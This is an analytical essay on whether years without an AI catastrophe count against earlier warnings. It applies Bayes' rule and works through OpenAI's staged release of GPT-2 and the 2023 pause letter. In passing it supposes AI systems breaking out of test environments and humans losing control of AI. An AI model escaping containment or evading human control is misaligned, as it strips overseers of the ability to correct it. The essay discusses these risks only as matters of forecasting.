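# Whether years without an AI catastrophe discredit earlier warnings

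## How uneventful years can count against a warning

Since at least the 2010s, researchers, philosophers and company leaders have warned that artificial intelligence (AI) could do great harm. The gravest warnings concern a catastrophe, meaning mass death or a lasting loss of human control over AI systems. Others concern smaller harms, such as faked videos in an election campaign. No AI catastrophe has happened. Critics often cite uneventful years, those that pass after a warning without the predicted harm, as a reason to disbelieve the next warning. Defenders answer that they always expected the danger to come later, or that somebody averted it.

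The dispute intensified again in late summer 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, then put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years at more than 10%. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) said he thought the number had no basis and complained that nobody seemed curious where it came from. A month later, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball pointed out that the claims were also old. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made the case in a 2014 book. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers, and in September 2026 he told the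 BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable".

### The critics' argument

The political scientist John Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, places AI at the end of a century of alarms. Between the world wars Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, said the next war would wipe out European civilisation. After the Second World War H. G. Wells wrote that the end of all life was close and inescapable. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, saw the world moving "ineluctably" towards a nuclear third world war. Later alarms were about Japan's rise, then China, then terrorism. Mueller writes that as those subsided, the alarmists were left with AI.

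Other critics tell the same story with different examples. The Irish Times' *AI is the latest obsession of the doomsday merchants* (2023), a humorous column, lists fears about nuclear war, the ozone layer and climate change before turning to AI. Robbins's *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now* (2026) goes back to 1014, when the Archbishop of York preached to an England overrun by Vikings that the world was nearing its end. Ben Landau-Taylor's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), in Palladium, gives the fullest version and also proposes a mechanism. In his account, intellectuals first describe a process that would destroy civilisation if it went to its extreme, and their reasoning is usually sound within its assumptions. Some of them then paint a vivid picture of how this could happen within a decade or two, on much looser assumptions. Journalists and activists spread the picture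 without the caveats. The public waits twenty or thirty years for the apocalypse and then loses interest, although no one has refuted the original argument.

A narrower form of the complaint concerns only AI's own record, not the other alarms. It appears in the headline of Mark O'Connell's 2026 Irish Times column, *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*.

1. For a century, respected people have forecast that some technology or rivalry would soon destroy civilisation.
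2. Time ran out on those forecasts, and civilisation is still here.
3. People have forecast an AI catastrophe for ten years or more, and none has come.
4. Forecasts of a kind that keeps failing deserve little belief.
5. So the current forecasts of an AI catastrophe deserve little belief.

The old alarms affect how seriously to take a new one before looking at its particulars. If the public appetite for doom is as large as the Palladium essay holds, experts would raise alarms whether or not the danger was real, so a warning alone would be poor evidence of danger. The ten quiet years of AI, by contrast, are evidence about the AI warnings themselves. Once it is clear what a given warning implied about timing, we can calculate how much the quiet years count against it.

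### Bayes' rule for an event that has not come

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, worked out that arithmetic for ordinary cases of waiting. In one, a tourist reaches a bus stop at 11.30 at night, when only 60% of the city's routes are still running. On a route that is running, one bus will come before midnight, and it is equally likely to come in any of the six five-minute slots. If no bus has come by 11.35, the chance that one will come drops from 60% to 56%. If there is still no bus, the chance is 43% by 11.45 and 20% by 11.55.

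The 60% is the prior, the probability a person gives to a claim before seeing some piece of evidence. The lower figures are posteriors, the probabilities after seeing it. Bayes' rule gives the posterior for each rival hypothesis by multiplying its prior by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one. The horizon is the period within which the event may come, and here it ends at midnight.

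For a warning, let *p* be the prior probability that the harm comes within the horizon. Let *F(t)* be the probability that it would have come by time *t*, supposing that it is coming within the horizon at all. If it is not coming, an uneventful period is certain. So:

posterior after no event by time *t* = *p* × (1 − *F(t)*) ÷ [*p* × (1 − *F(t)*) + (1 − *p*)]

The same rule is easier to use with odds, the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation. The new odds are the old odds times the likelihood ratio, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) defines as the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For an uneventful period, that ratio is 1 − *F(t)*. At 11.45 half the slots have passed, so the ratio is 0.5 and the odds on a bus fall from 60:40 to 30:40, a probability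 of 43%.

Writing it this way helps to locate a disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people with very different priors can still agree on how strongly a hypothesis predicts the data. If a critic who starts at 1% and a defender who starts at 50% accept the same *F(t)*, three quiet years must cut their odds by the same factor. If they differ over *F(t)*, they disagree about when the harm was due, and they can check what the warner said.

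### Why silence always counts for something

Whenever *F(t)* is above zero, the likelihood ratio is below one and the posterior is below the prior. An uneventful period is therefore some evidence against any warning under which the harm could already have happened. The slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is wrong if taken literally. But if the harm could not have happened yet under a warning, for instance because the warning concerns machines that nobody has built, *F(t)* is zero, the ratio is exactly one, and the quiet years are no evidence either way.

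Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the most pessimistic of those who warn about AI, argues for the critics' premise in Read the Sequences' *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*. His example is a congressional hearing in February 1942, where a questioner pointed out to Earl Warren, then a senior California official, that Japanese-Americans had committed no sabotage. Warren replied that this was the most ominous sign of all, since it suggested that they were timing their attack. But a loyal population is more likely to commit no sabotage than a disloyal one that is waiting to attack, so the calm should have reassured Warren at least a little. A defender of AI warnings who treats quiet years as a sign of growing danger makes the same mistake, unless there is some reason why quiet years would be more likely if AI is dangerous than if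 it is safe.

Yudkowsky adds that a theory that explains every outcome equally well is worthless. That standard is hard for warnings without dates to meet, and the Palladium essay observes that Yudkowsky deliberately gives none.

Confidence in a warning can still rise over uneventful years, because people observe more than the absence of a catastrophe. If AI systems also improve faster than the warner expected, or break out of their test environments, each of these observations has its own likelihood ratio, and the product of all the ratios may be above one. Under Bayes' rule, the absence of a catastrophe must still be included, and there must be a reason for counting it in the warning's favour.

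### How much three quiet years are worth

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of catastrophe and spreads it evenly over the next 30 years. After three uneventful years, a tenth of that period has passed, so *F(t)* is 0.1 and the likelihood ratio is 0.90. The probability of catastrophe falls from 10% to 9.1%.

Most people who warn about AI expect the danger to grow as systems become more capable, rather than being spread evenly. They expect a rising hazard rate, which is the chance that the event happens in the next period given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rises steadily from zero, the accumulated risk grows with the square of the time elapsed. The first three years out of 30 then contain only 1% of the risk, and getting through them lowers a 10% forecast to 9.9%. A bolder forecast has to fall much further. Someone who gives a 50% chance of catastrophe, spread evenly over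 five years, has to lower it to 29% after three years without one.

| Forecast at the start | Likelihood ratio after three uneventful years | Chance that the harm is still to come | Chance in the next year, at the start and after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, even over 30 years | 0.90 | 9.1% | 0.33%, then 0.34% |
| 10% over 30 years, rising hazard | 0.99 | 9.9% | 0.01%, then 0.08% |
| 50%, even over 5 years | 0.40 | 29% | 10%, then 14% |

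In the last two columns, the total chance falls with each quiet year while the chance for the coming year rises. Falk and colleagues illustrate this with a scene from a Graham Greene novel, in which six guests take turns pulling crackers from a barrel that may contain a bomb. If the chance that there is a bomb is one in two, the first guest faces a risk of one in twelve. After five harmless crackers, the chance that there was ever a bomb has dropped to one in seven, but the last guest faces that entire one-in-seven risk. A critic who says the warning looks weaker than it did and a defender who says next year is more dangerous than last year can therefore both be right.

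These ratios compare a harm that is coming with one that is not. Quiet years have a smaller effect on how we should judge the forecaster. Three quiet years had a probability of 99% under the 10% forecast with risk spread evenly over time, and 100% under a forecast of no risk, a ratio of 0.99. Even if Hubinger's whole decade passes quietly, the ratio for a 10% forecast against a forecast of zero will be 0.90. Someone who began undecided between the two would then give the 10% forecast a 47% chance of being right and the zero forecast 53%.

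Mueller anticipates this and resents it. Morgenthau lost credibility as time went by because he had been so certain, whereas the current alarmists have been "cagey", and if everyone is still here in ten years they can announce that they were 90 percent right. He has a point. If Morgenthau's forecast meant a 95% chance of world war within thirty years, the ratio by 2009 was 0.05, and the same undecided person would have ended at about 5 to 95. A quiet decade cannot discredit a hedged forecast that much, but it would do just as little to vindicate a critic who said zero. Collecting many forecasts from the same person can expose a habitual hedger. If a warner gives 10% to each of twenty unrelated harms and none of them happens, the chance of that was only 12% by the warner's own numbers. Twenty people giving 10% to the same extinction cannot be tested this way, because their forecasts all depend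 on a single outcome.

### What seven quiet years rule out

A simpler calculation needs no prior. Suppose the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe, *r*, was the same throughout the seven years from 2019 to 2026. The chance of getting through all seven is (1 − *r*)⁷, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 35%. Seven uneventful years therefore exclude only yearly risks above about 35%, at 95% confidence. Even a yearly risk of 20% would leave a 21% chance of seven years without a catastrophe. Hubinger's figure of 10% in a decade is about 1% a year, which gives a 93% chance of seven uneventful years. Excluding that figure by the same method would take about 284 years without a catastrophe.

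Medicine has a routine for the same problem, because drug trials often end without a case of a feared side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who pool such trials, warns that zero events do not show a treatment to be harmless. If no one in a group of more than thirty patients suffered the harm, the guide's shortcut puts the 95% upper limit on its probability at 3 divided by the number of patients. The guide also tells reviewers to check how many patients the trial followed, for how long, and how thoroughly anyone looked for the harm.

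If anything, the comparison with patients makes the AI record look more informative than it is. Patients in a trial take the same drug, but the AI systems of 2019 and 2026 have little in common. If the risk depends on what the systems can do, the early years were hardly a test of the later systems, and seven uneventful years are even weaker evidence of a low risk in the eighth than the 35% figure implies.

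The century of alarms is a short record too. The Palladium essay's main predecessors to AI can be counted as five: war from the air, nuclear weapons, overpopulation, pollution with resource depletion, and global warming. If each had the same independent chance of proving right, five failures exclude only chances above about 45%. Excluding 10% would take 29 failures. The list also has a selection effect, since nobody would be left to add a successful prediction of extinction. Critics can reply that they don't need to exclude anything, because with no successes on record it is reasonable to start with a low probability and require a separate argument for each new alarm. That seems right, and Landau-Taylor asks for little more in the essay than that readers judge each prediction on its technical merits. Landau-Taylor also concedes that the failure of the vivid pictures may have little bearing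 on the abstract case behind them.

### Five explanations of an uneventful period

An uneventful period may have any of five explanations, and more than one can hold at once.

1. The warning was wrong. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) popularised the idea that overpopulation would bring mass starvation and collapse within the 1970s. The decade ended without either, and food is far more abundant today. When a forecast had a date and the conditions it named were in place, this is the explanation to beat.

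2. The horizon has not passed. Hubinger's decade runs to 2036. The explanation is a good one if the warner fixed the horizon beforehand, and a weaker one if the date, or the level of ability at which danger is said to begin, moves up after each quiet spell.

3. The precondition was not met, meaning that something the harm required did not yet exist. From 1950 the physicist Leo Szilard popularised the idea of a cobalt bomb, built to spread long-lasting radioactive fallout, and many people came to fear that such weapons would kill all life. Nobody built one. The years since are no evidence about what cobalt bombs would do, though the Palladium essay gives a separate reason for doubt: weather spreads fallout too unevenly to cover the globe. A warner who also said when the precondition would arrive can still be wrong about that.

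4. Precautions worked. A warning that leads people to prevent the harm is self-defeating, and looks false afterwards. Some of the critics' own examples may belong here. The Irish Times counts the ozone layer among the false alarms, but manufacturers replaced the chemicals that were destroying it. Mueller, explaining why Morgenthau's war never came, approvingly quotes a newspaper editorial to the effect that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. Since every failed prophet can claim to have saved the world, the claim needs evidence that somebody took the precaution and that the harm was likely without it.

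5. The harm came in a smaller or less visible form. Baldwin's next war arrived within seven years of his speech, and bombers burned London, Dresden and Tokyo. European civilisation survived. Landau-Taylor credits those who feared the bombing of cities with foreseeing its shape, while holding that they greatly overestimated its effects. Whether Baldwin was wrong depends on whether the claim under test is that bombers would devastate cities or that they would end civilisation. Less visible harms raise the medical reviewers' question of how hard anyone looked. If investigators never trace a fraud or a break-in to the AI system that helped with it, the year goes down as uneventful.

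## GPT-2, the language model withheld in 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a little-known research lab, announced a language model called GPT-2 but said it would not publish the full version. A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict the next word, so it can continue any text a user types in. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports that GPT-2 was trained on 8 million web pages and that the full model had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), more than ten times as many as its predecessor. Given a line or two, it could write a page of coherent prose, though not reliably. About half its attempts were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit. It did worse on technical subjects, and it sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

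OpenAI could imagine four malicious uses for models of this kind:

1. generating misleading news articles;
2. impersonating people online;
3. automating abusive or faked posts on social media;
4. automating spam and phishing, the messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money.

Because of these concerns, OpenAI published only a much smaller version of the model, along with a technical paper. It withheld the training data, the training code and the full model's weights (its trained parameters). OpenAI called this an "experiment in responsible disclosure" and said it was not sure the decision was right. It expected that other groups could reproduce the work, so withholding the model would at best allow time for a discussion. In the announcement, OpenAI named fraud, abuse and propaganda as the harms and advised the public to become more sceptical of text online. It made no claim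 about mass death or loss of human control.

OpenAI gave no date for any of this. Jack Clark, its policy director, said in an interview for MIT Technology Review's *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019) that people could use the technology for disinformation or propaganda if it matured, which he thought would take "one or two years". His estimate extends to about early 2021.

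### How the phrase "too dangerous to release" arose

The phrase "too dangerous to release" does not appear in OpenAI's announcement. It appeared in the press within a day, in the headline of Cockburn's *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (2019) in the Independent. The article's second paragraph reports only that OpenAI worried about misuse. Wired's headline had "too dangerous to make public". A third headline, which James Vincent of The Verge quoted in *AI researchers debate ethics of sharing* (2019), described OpenAI as locking up a powerful intelligence for the good of humanity. By the end of the year, the phrase was being attributed to OpenAI more firmly, and IFLScience's *The creators of this fake news generator once said it was too dangerous to release* presented it as the lab's own description. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who writes about AI for general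 readers, called the headline version "overwrought".

OpenAI was partly responsible for this. It gave journalists an early look on the condition that they not publish before a set time, and it let MIT Technology Review try the full tool. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained on Twitter that no researcher he knew of had seen the large model. The Next Web, which mocked the affair, blamed the lab for sending reporters an email that was half about GPT-2 and half about the ethics of releasing such systems generally. OpenAI's staff said afterwards that they had been unsure whether the model was dangerous. Miles Brundage, an OpenAI researcher, told Vincent that people should distinguish what OpenAI said from what others said. He conceded that the lab "should have been more precise" about which risks came from GPT-2 and which from later, stronger systems.

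The warning in the headlines, that GPT-2 itself was dangerous, was wrong. OpenAI was warning about a type of model that was getting better, and GPT-2 was an early example.

### The objections of 2019

Most language researchers disliked OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching group fast.ai, summed up their reaction as being that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to keep it back except to attract attention. According to VentureBeat's *AI Weekly experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat*, critics including François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, called the decision a publicity stunt and fearmongering. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, complained of a "puffy press release" with an animation of dancing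 words in his post "OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues", which Zeus News carried. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that every new human can also generate fake news, and asked whether people should stop making babies.

A more serious complaint was that OpenAI had broken the field's habit of publishing everything. Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* described OpenAI as the first major research group known to have kept AI work secret for safety reasons. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor and director of machine-learning research at the chip company Nvidia, called the reasoning "Malicious BS" in a tweet. She told Vincent that few academics could afford the computing power to rebuild GPT-2 but a state with a propaganda office could, so withholding the model would shut out people who might study it without stopping the most worrying users. Sebastian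 Ruder, another language researcher, added in *GPT-2, Sequence generation in arbitrary order* that closed models keep well-meaning people from building defences.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected to the term "responsible disclosure". In computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw waits to publish it until the maker has repaired it. Fake news has no equivalent maker who could fix the problem, and EFF pointed out that OpenAI had set no date for a full release. It also complained that the lab had published a bullet-point list of risks instead of a rigorous assessment.

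Delip Rao, who had worked on detecting fake news, discussed the evidence in the most detail. He told Vincent that the quality of the writing rarely limits a disinformation campaign, because much fake news consists of pieces copied from other stories. Spam filters also rely on signals such as the sender's internet address and recent activity, not on bad prose. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, similarly told MIT Technology Review that people can easily write fake news without AI.

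The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI's decision because a model could cheaply write large numbers of fake public comments, each worded differently. This partly answers Rao, since varied text is harder to spot than copied text. OpenAI's own researchers mostly argued for caution. Brundage and his colleague Amanda Askell said they were not highly confident that good uses would outweigh bad ones. Brundage also argued that publication is irreversible and that it was better to have the debate before the threat arrived.

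That is a reasonable defence of delay, and it would hold even if GPT-2 turned out to be harmless. But it makes the warning harder to test. If the warning is about a "broader class of systems", its defenders can always explain a year without harm from one model by saying that model was too weak. Clark's time frame of one or two years is valuable because critics can check it.

Another argument from the debate, recorded in Wikipedia's *GPT-2*, was itself an appeal to uneventful years. According to this argument, thirty years of Photoshop had left society relatively unscathed, even though any schoolchild could use it to fake a picture, because everybody knew that Photoshop existed. OpenAI should therefore publish the model. OpenAI also relied on public awareness, but to justify a slow release, hoping that people would use the delay to learn to distrust what they read.

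### Nine months of staged release

In May 2019 OpenAI called its approach "staged release", which means publishing a family of models in steps, smaller ones first, so that people can study each one before the next comes out. OpenAI published four sizes of GPT-2 over almost nine months.

| Date in 2019 | Size of the model published | Time in public before OpenAI's November findings |
|---|---|---|
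| 14 February | 124 million parameters | almost nine months |
| May | 355 million | about six months |
| 20 August | 774 million | eleven weeks |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | none |

(OpenAI's earliest posts give slightly lower figures for the three smaller models.) The last date comes from ADTmag's *OpenAI Language Model Update* (2019).

Some outside researchers could study the larger models before their public release, under an agreement with OpenAI. Cornell University examined how readily people believe machine-written news. The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism studied propaganda, the University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied the detection of machine-written text. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) includes the template agreement, which required partners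 to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it and allowed OpenAI to refuse approval only on safety grounds. Several of the partners' researchers also co-wrote that report, so the main record of how the warning fared comes from the people who issued it and their collaborators.

OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, published on 20 August, reported that the lab had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that Nvidia had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters. It added that nobody had yet publicly released a model of the full size. Later that month, two Brown University graduate students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a copy called OpenGPT-2. *How to Share Dangerous AI*, an item in the newsletter The Batch, reported that they spent about $50,000 on computing and that neither had a background in language modelling. Withholding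 GPT-2 therefore kept a model like the full version out of public hands for about six months rather than nine.

Observers disagreed about whether those months were useful. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) collected several opinions that August. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, a consortium to which OpenAI belonged, called the experiment useful for the discussion it provoked. Cohen thought it had slowed work on countermeasures more than it had slowed copying, because large language models were the best tools for detecting their own output. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, doubted that a staged release did much good for a model so easy to replicate, but liked the precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the intention but questioned "all the fanfare". His institute had adopted a staged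 release for its own fake-news model, Grover. Clark replied that a field hoping to build much more powerful systems would need historical examples of how to handle them, and that somebody had to create the first ones.

### What OpenAI and its partners found

OpenAI published the full model in November with a short list of findings. Three of them suggested that the capacity for harm was real.

In the first study, Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of the group Politiwatch had each of the three larger GPT-2 models write 300 news stories from the opening sentence of a New York Times article about a seized North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray advertisements, and nobody picked the best stories by hand. For each model, 200 people recruited online read one story apiece and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the three ratings into a credibility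 score from 1 to 10. The 355-million-parameter model averaged 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. With samples of that size, the difference between the last two scores was not statistically significant. Some readers suspected fake news, but none of them indicated that they thought a machine had written the story. One noticed that it mentioned two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea.

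Everyone in that survey read a machine-written story, so it has no scores for human writing to compare with. An earlier study by the same two researchers included human-written articles. In one group, 72% of readers found GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, but a person had chosen which of the model's outputs to show.

The Middlebury researchers tested whether GPT-2 could produce propaganda. They fine-tuned it (trained it further on a narrower body of text) with four collections of extremist writing: white-supremacist manifestos, speeches by the leader of Islamic State, anarchist magazines and Marxist-Leninist tracts. They then had each version complete a sentence about the greatest danger facing the world. Each version quickly learned its source's vocabulary, and a clustering program could sort most of the output by ideology. The white-supremacist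 version at one point produced a call for the destruction of Christianity, apparently because one of the manifestos sets out its opponents' arguments at length. The experiment showed that a small team could make a tool for generating extremist propaganda, but it did not measure whether the text would persuade anybody.

Detection was the third worry. OpenAI's best detector labelled about 95% of samples correctly in a test where half came from GPT-2 and half from web pages. In August the lab had estimated that a filter in everyday use would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time. If one forum post in a hundred came from a model, and the detector erred 5% of the time on both kinds of text, then out of 10,000 posts it would catch 95 of the 100 written by a model and also flag 495 written by people. About five alarms in six would be false.

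OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Solaiman and colleagues based this finding on monitoring public websites and anonymous forums where people had previously organised disinformation or hate campaigns. They saw some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly from people who showed little technical understanding. They attributed this talk to press coverage, and it had declined by mid-May. Later they saw discussion of spam and phishing, but no sign of anyone writing the code. The researchers said that skilled criminals and states are hard to observe, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

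OpenAI released the full model in November on the grounds that it was only slightly more convincing than the one already in circulation and that motivated people could build their own. In doing so, OpenAI did not withdraw its warning. Judged against the previous release, each step in a staged release looks safer, whether or not the text is harmless.

### Clark's reckoning in 2024

Five years later Clark, who by then had left OpenAI and was working at Anthropic, reviewed the announcement in *Import AI 375*, an issue of his newsletter. He wrote that the misuses it listed had "absolutely" all happened, but mostly with significantly better systems that came out far later. OpenAI had thought the misuses were imminent, but he judged that they were further off and, at least up to 2024, less significant than it expected. People were using AI maliciously, he wrote, but "the internet still has integrity".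 He thought the most disruptive use was probably one that OpenAI hadn't listed, which was filling the web with low-grade text to make money.

Clark thinks the team erred by asking what an evil OpenAI would do with GPT-2, since few organisations, even among intelligence agencies, had comparable skills. Misuse became widespread only once the technology was very easy to use, through products such as ChatGPT. Abuse of synthetic images had likewise risen once simple tools for making them appeared. Solaiman and colleagues had partly foreseen this in 2019. They predicted that somebody would eventually build an easy public interface and that it would be a substantial threat, but they could not say when.

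Clark draws several lessons for people who work on AI policy. Imagining a misuse does not enable anyone to forecast when it will happen or how bad it will be. Strong claims need strong evidence, and OpenAI had run too few experiments. It had a study comparing synthetic news with real news, but no similar study to support its claim about impersonation. Breaking a norm because of an imagined future also provokes a reaction. Clark suspects that the slow release encouraged other groups to build and publish models of similar capability, including OpenGPT-2, Grover and Salesforce's CTRL, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. He thinks there would have been fewer copies if OpenAI had simply published GPT-2.

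Clark argues that restraint could not have worked for long either, because nobody can control a technology that becomes more than a hundred times cheaper in five years. He takes an outside estimate that GPT-2 cost about $50,000 to train in 2019 and doubles it to $100,000 to be safe. He estimates that the same training cost $250 in 2024, or $500 if he doubles that too.

The experience left him wary of confident policies based on a single picture of the future, including licences for AI developers and worldwide halts to development. He warned that governments seldom give back powers they acquire. He still supported one proposal from the 2019 announcement, that governments should monitor what AI systems can do and how they affect society. He did not conclude that warnings are worthless, and wrote that significant regulation might prove necessary if the technology kept improving as he expected.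 But he worried that he and others were now making equally confident claims about GPT-4 and Claude 3.

This is unusually candid testimony from someone who helped issue the warning, and it deserves weight, though more on some points than on others. He says himself that his explanation for the copies is a suspicion. OpenGPT-2 fits it well, since its makers published partly to show that they could. But others in 2019 copied OpenAI's caution. The Grover team and the company AI21 held back their larger models, Hugging Face kept some of its own private, and Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who had planned to publish a replica, changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Several of these groups would probably have built large models anyway.

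### Direction, timing and severity

OpenAI was right about the kinds of misuse to expect. By Clark's account all four occurred, and anyone who thought in 2019 that language models would never be useful to spammers or impostors was wrong. But spam, phishing and fake news were already common, and it took no great foresight to predict that people would use a better writing tool for them. The main development Clark reports that OpenAI did not predict was the large volume of cheap text written for profit, which was arguably harder to foresee.

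The warning was wrong about timing. Clark says that OpenAI thought the misuses were imminent and that they came much later. Read literally, his 2019 remark was correct, because he said only that people *could* use the technology for propaganda, and the Middlebury team showed within eight months that this was possible. But a warning that only asserts a possibility is hard to prove wrong, and Clark does not defend his remark this way. The first explanation for an uneventful period, that the warning was mistaken, therefore applies to the early date.

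By November 2019, OpenAI had watched for nine months and found no strong evidence of misuse, but those months were too poor a test to show that the warning had failed. The full model was not public until the last day, and the next largest had been out for only eleven weeks. If serious misuse needed the best model, most people could not have carried it out before then. Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that substantial research between the stages of a release can take weeks, months and sometimes years. Medical reviewers also ask of drug trials how thoroughly anyone looked for harm, and the same question applies here. OpenAI was watching public forums, where it could see amateurs but not the best-equipped suspects, who worked in private.

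Bayes' rule can take account of poor visibility. Let *d* be the probability that watchers would notice the misuse if it occurred. The likelihood ratio for a period in which nobody notices any, assuming no false alarms, is then:

1 − *d* × *F(t)*

Suppose someone in February 2019 gave a 70% chance to serious misuse within two years, spread evenly over that time. After nine months, *F(t)* is 0.375. If observers were sure to notice any misuse, seeing none lowers the 70% to 59%. If they would have noticed only three cases in ten, it falls to 67%. If the misuse could not begin until the full model was released, it stays at 70%.

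| What the person assumes about the nine months | Likelihood ratio | Chance of misuse within the two years |
|---|---|---|
| Watchers would notice any misuse | 0.63 | 59% |
| Watchers would notice three cases in ten | 0.89 | 67% |
| Misuse had to wait for the full model | 1.00 | 70% |

The years after November 2019 are better evidence of how dangerous GPT-2 was, because anyone could then download the full model and OpenAI's precaution can no longer explain the lack of serious harm. If GPT-2 had been highly effective for propaganda, the effects should have appeared in those years, but Clark says the misuses came mostly with much better systems. That counts heavily against the idea that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release. It also weakens any claim that the staged release averted a disaster, although the delay may have had smaller benefits, such as time to build detectors.

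Severity is the hardest part to settle. Clark gives a judgement without figures, and it covers events only up to 2024. The harms on the list also often go uncounted, because victims of phishing seldom learn whether a model wrote the message, and a detector with a 5% error rate will not help much. Still, Rao's reasons for expecting less harm have held up well. Solaiman and colleagues learned from conversations with experts that platforms catch abuse largely by tracking accounts, addresses and timing, which better prose does not disguise. This reassured them somewhat in 2019. If OpenAI had given it more weight in February, the announcement might have been calmer.

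The GPT-2 case has limited value in the dispute over catastrophe, because no one at OpenAI forecast one. Critics who treat it as a failed prophecy of doom, as some did again in 2026 when Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos, are judging the headlines rather than OpenAI's actual warning. The case is fair evidence, though, of how well a lab can predict misuse. OpenAI's team was capable and understood its own technology better than almost anyone, and it foresaw the kinds of misuse but was wrong about how soon they would come and how much damage they would do. If a later warning from a lab also rests on a list of imaginable uses with few experiments to support it, its dates and scale deserve the same doubt.

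## The 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause

On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a far more capable descendant of GPT-2. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked every leading lab to take part in a way that outsiders could verify, and it asked governments to impose a halt if the labs did not agree quickly. Other AI research could continue during the pause, while labs and independent experts wrote shared safety rules for outside experts to audit.

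The institute is a non-profit group that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. Kahn (2023) reported in Fortune that the letter had more than 1,100 signatories on the day it became public. By early May it had 27,565. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in the field, Elon Musk, and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Connor Leahy, who as a student had decided not to publish a copy of GPT-2, signed as the head of an AI company.

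### Four questions and no dates

The signatories expressed their fears as four questions. The first two were whether people should let machines flood the world's information channels with propaganda and untruth, and whether they should automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones. The last two, which are the only ones that describe a catastrophe, were whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart and replace them, and whether they should risk losing control of civilisation.

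The letter gives no date for any of the four, and its only word about timing is "eventually". Six months was the proposed length of the pause, not a forecast of when something would go wrong. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter's date, the Future of Life Institute conceded that the work it wanted done would "undoubtedly" take longer than six months. It hoped that competing companies would use the pause to start coordinating.

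In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says the six-month length puzzled him until a colleague, a long-standing sceptic about AI doom, explained why he had signed. GPT-4 had made researchers' papers on the safety of ChatGPT obsolete within months, and they wondered whether the papers they were now writing on GPT-4 would become obsolete too. That is a respectable reason for a pause, even for someone who doesn't expect a catastrophe.

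Aaronson also wanted the signatories to say what was dangerous about GPT-4. If the problem was that it was too stupid, he argued, a smarter successor should be safer, and labs ought to hurry. If it was too smart, the signatories should say so. The institute came closest to answering when it wrote that AI systems were growing more powerful and that "we don't know their upper bound". It acknowledged that it might be wrong to expect human-level AI sooner than many people did.

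The letter's main demand is that labs bear the burden of proof, developing powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be good and the risks manageable. Years without a catastrophe cannot falsify that rule, but they can count against the belief behind it, that models beyond GPT-4 might be dangerous enough to need it.

Critics have argued that the letter failed to obtain a pause, that a pause would have sacrificed too much, and that the fears expressed in the letter proved false. Only the last criticism is about whether the warning was right.

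### The pause that nobody took

The labs did not pause. Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI?* (2023), published that October, stated in its headline that the letter hadn't worked. It described newer and more capable models from OpenAI and a rush of investment by Meta and Amazon. A year after the letter, Anthony Aguirre, who directs the institute and organised the letter, agreed in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that the companies had if anything sped up.

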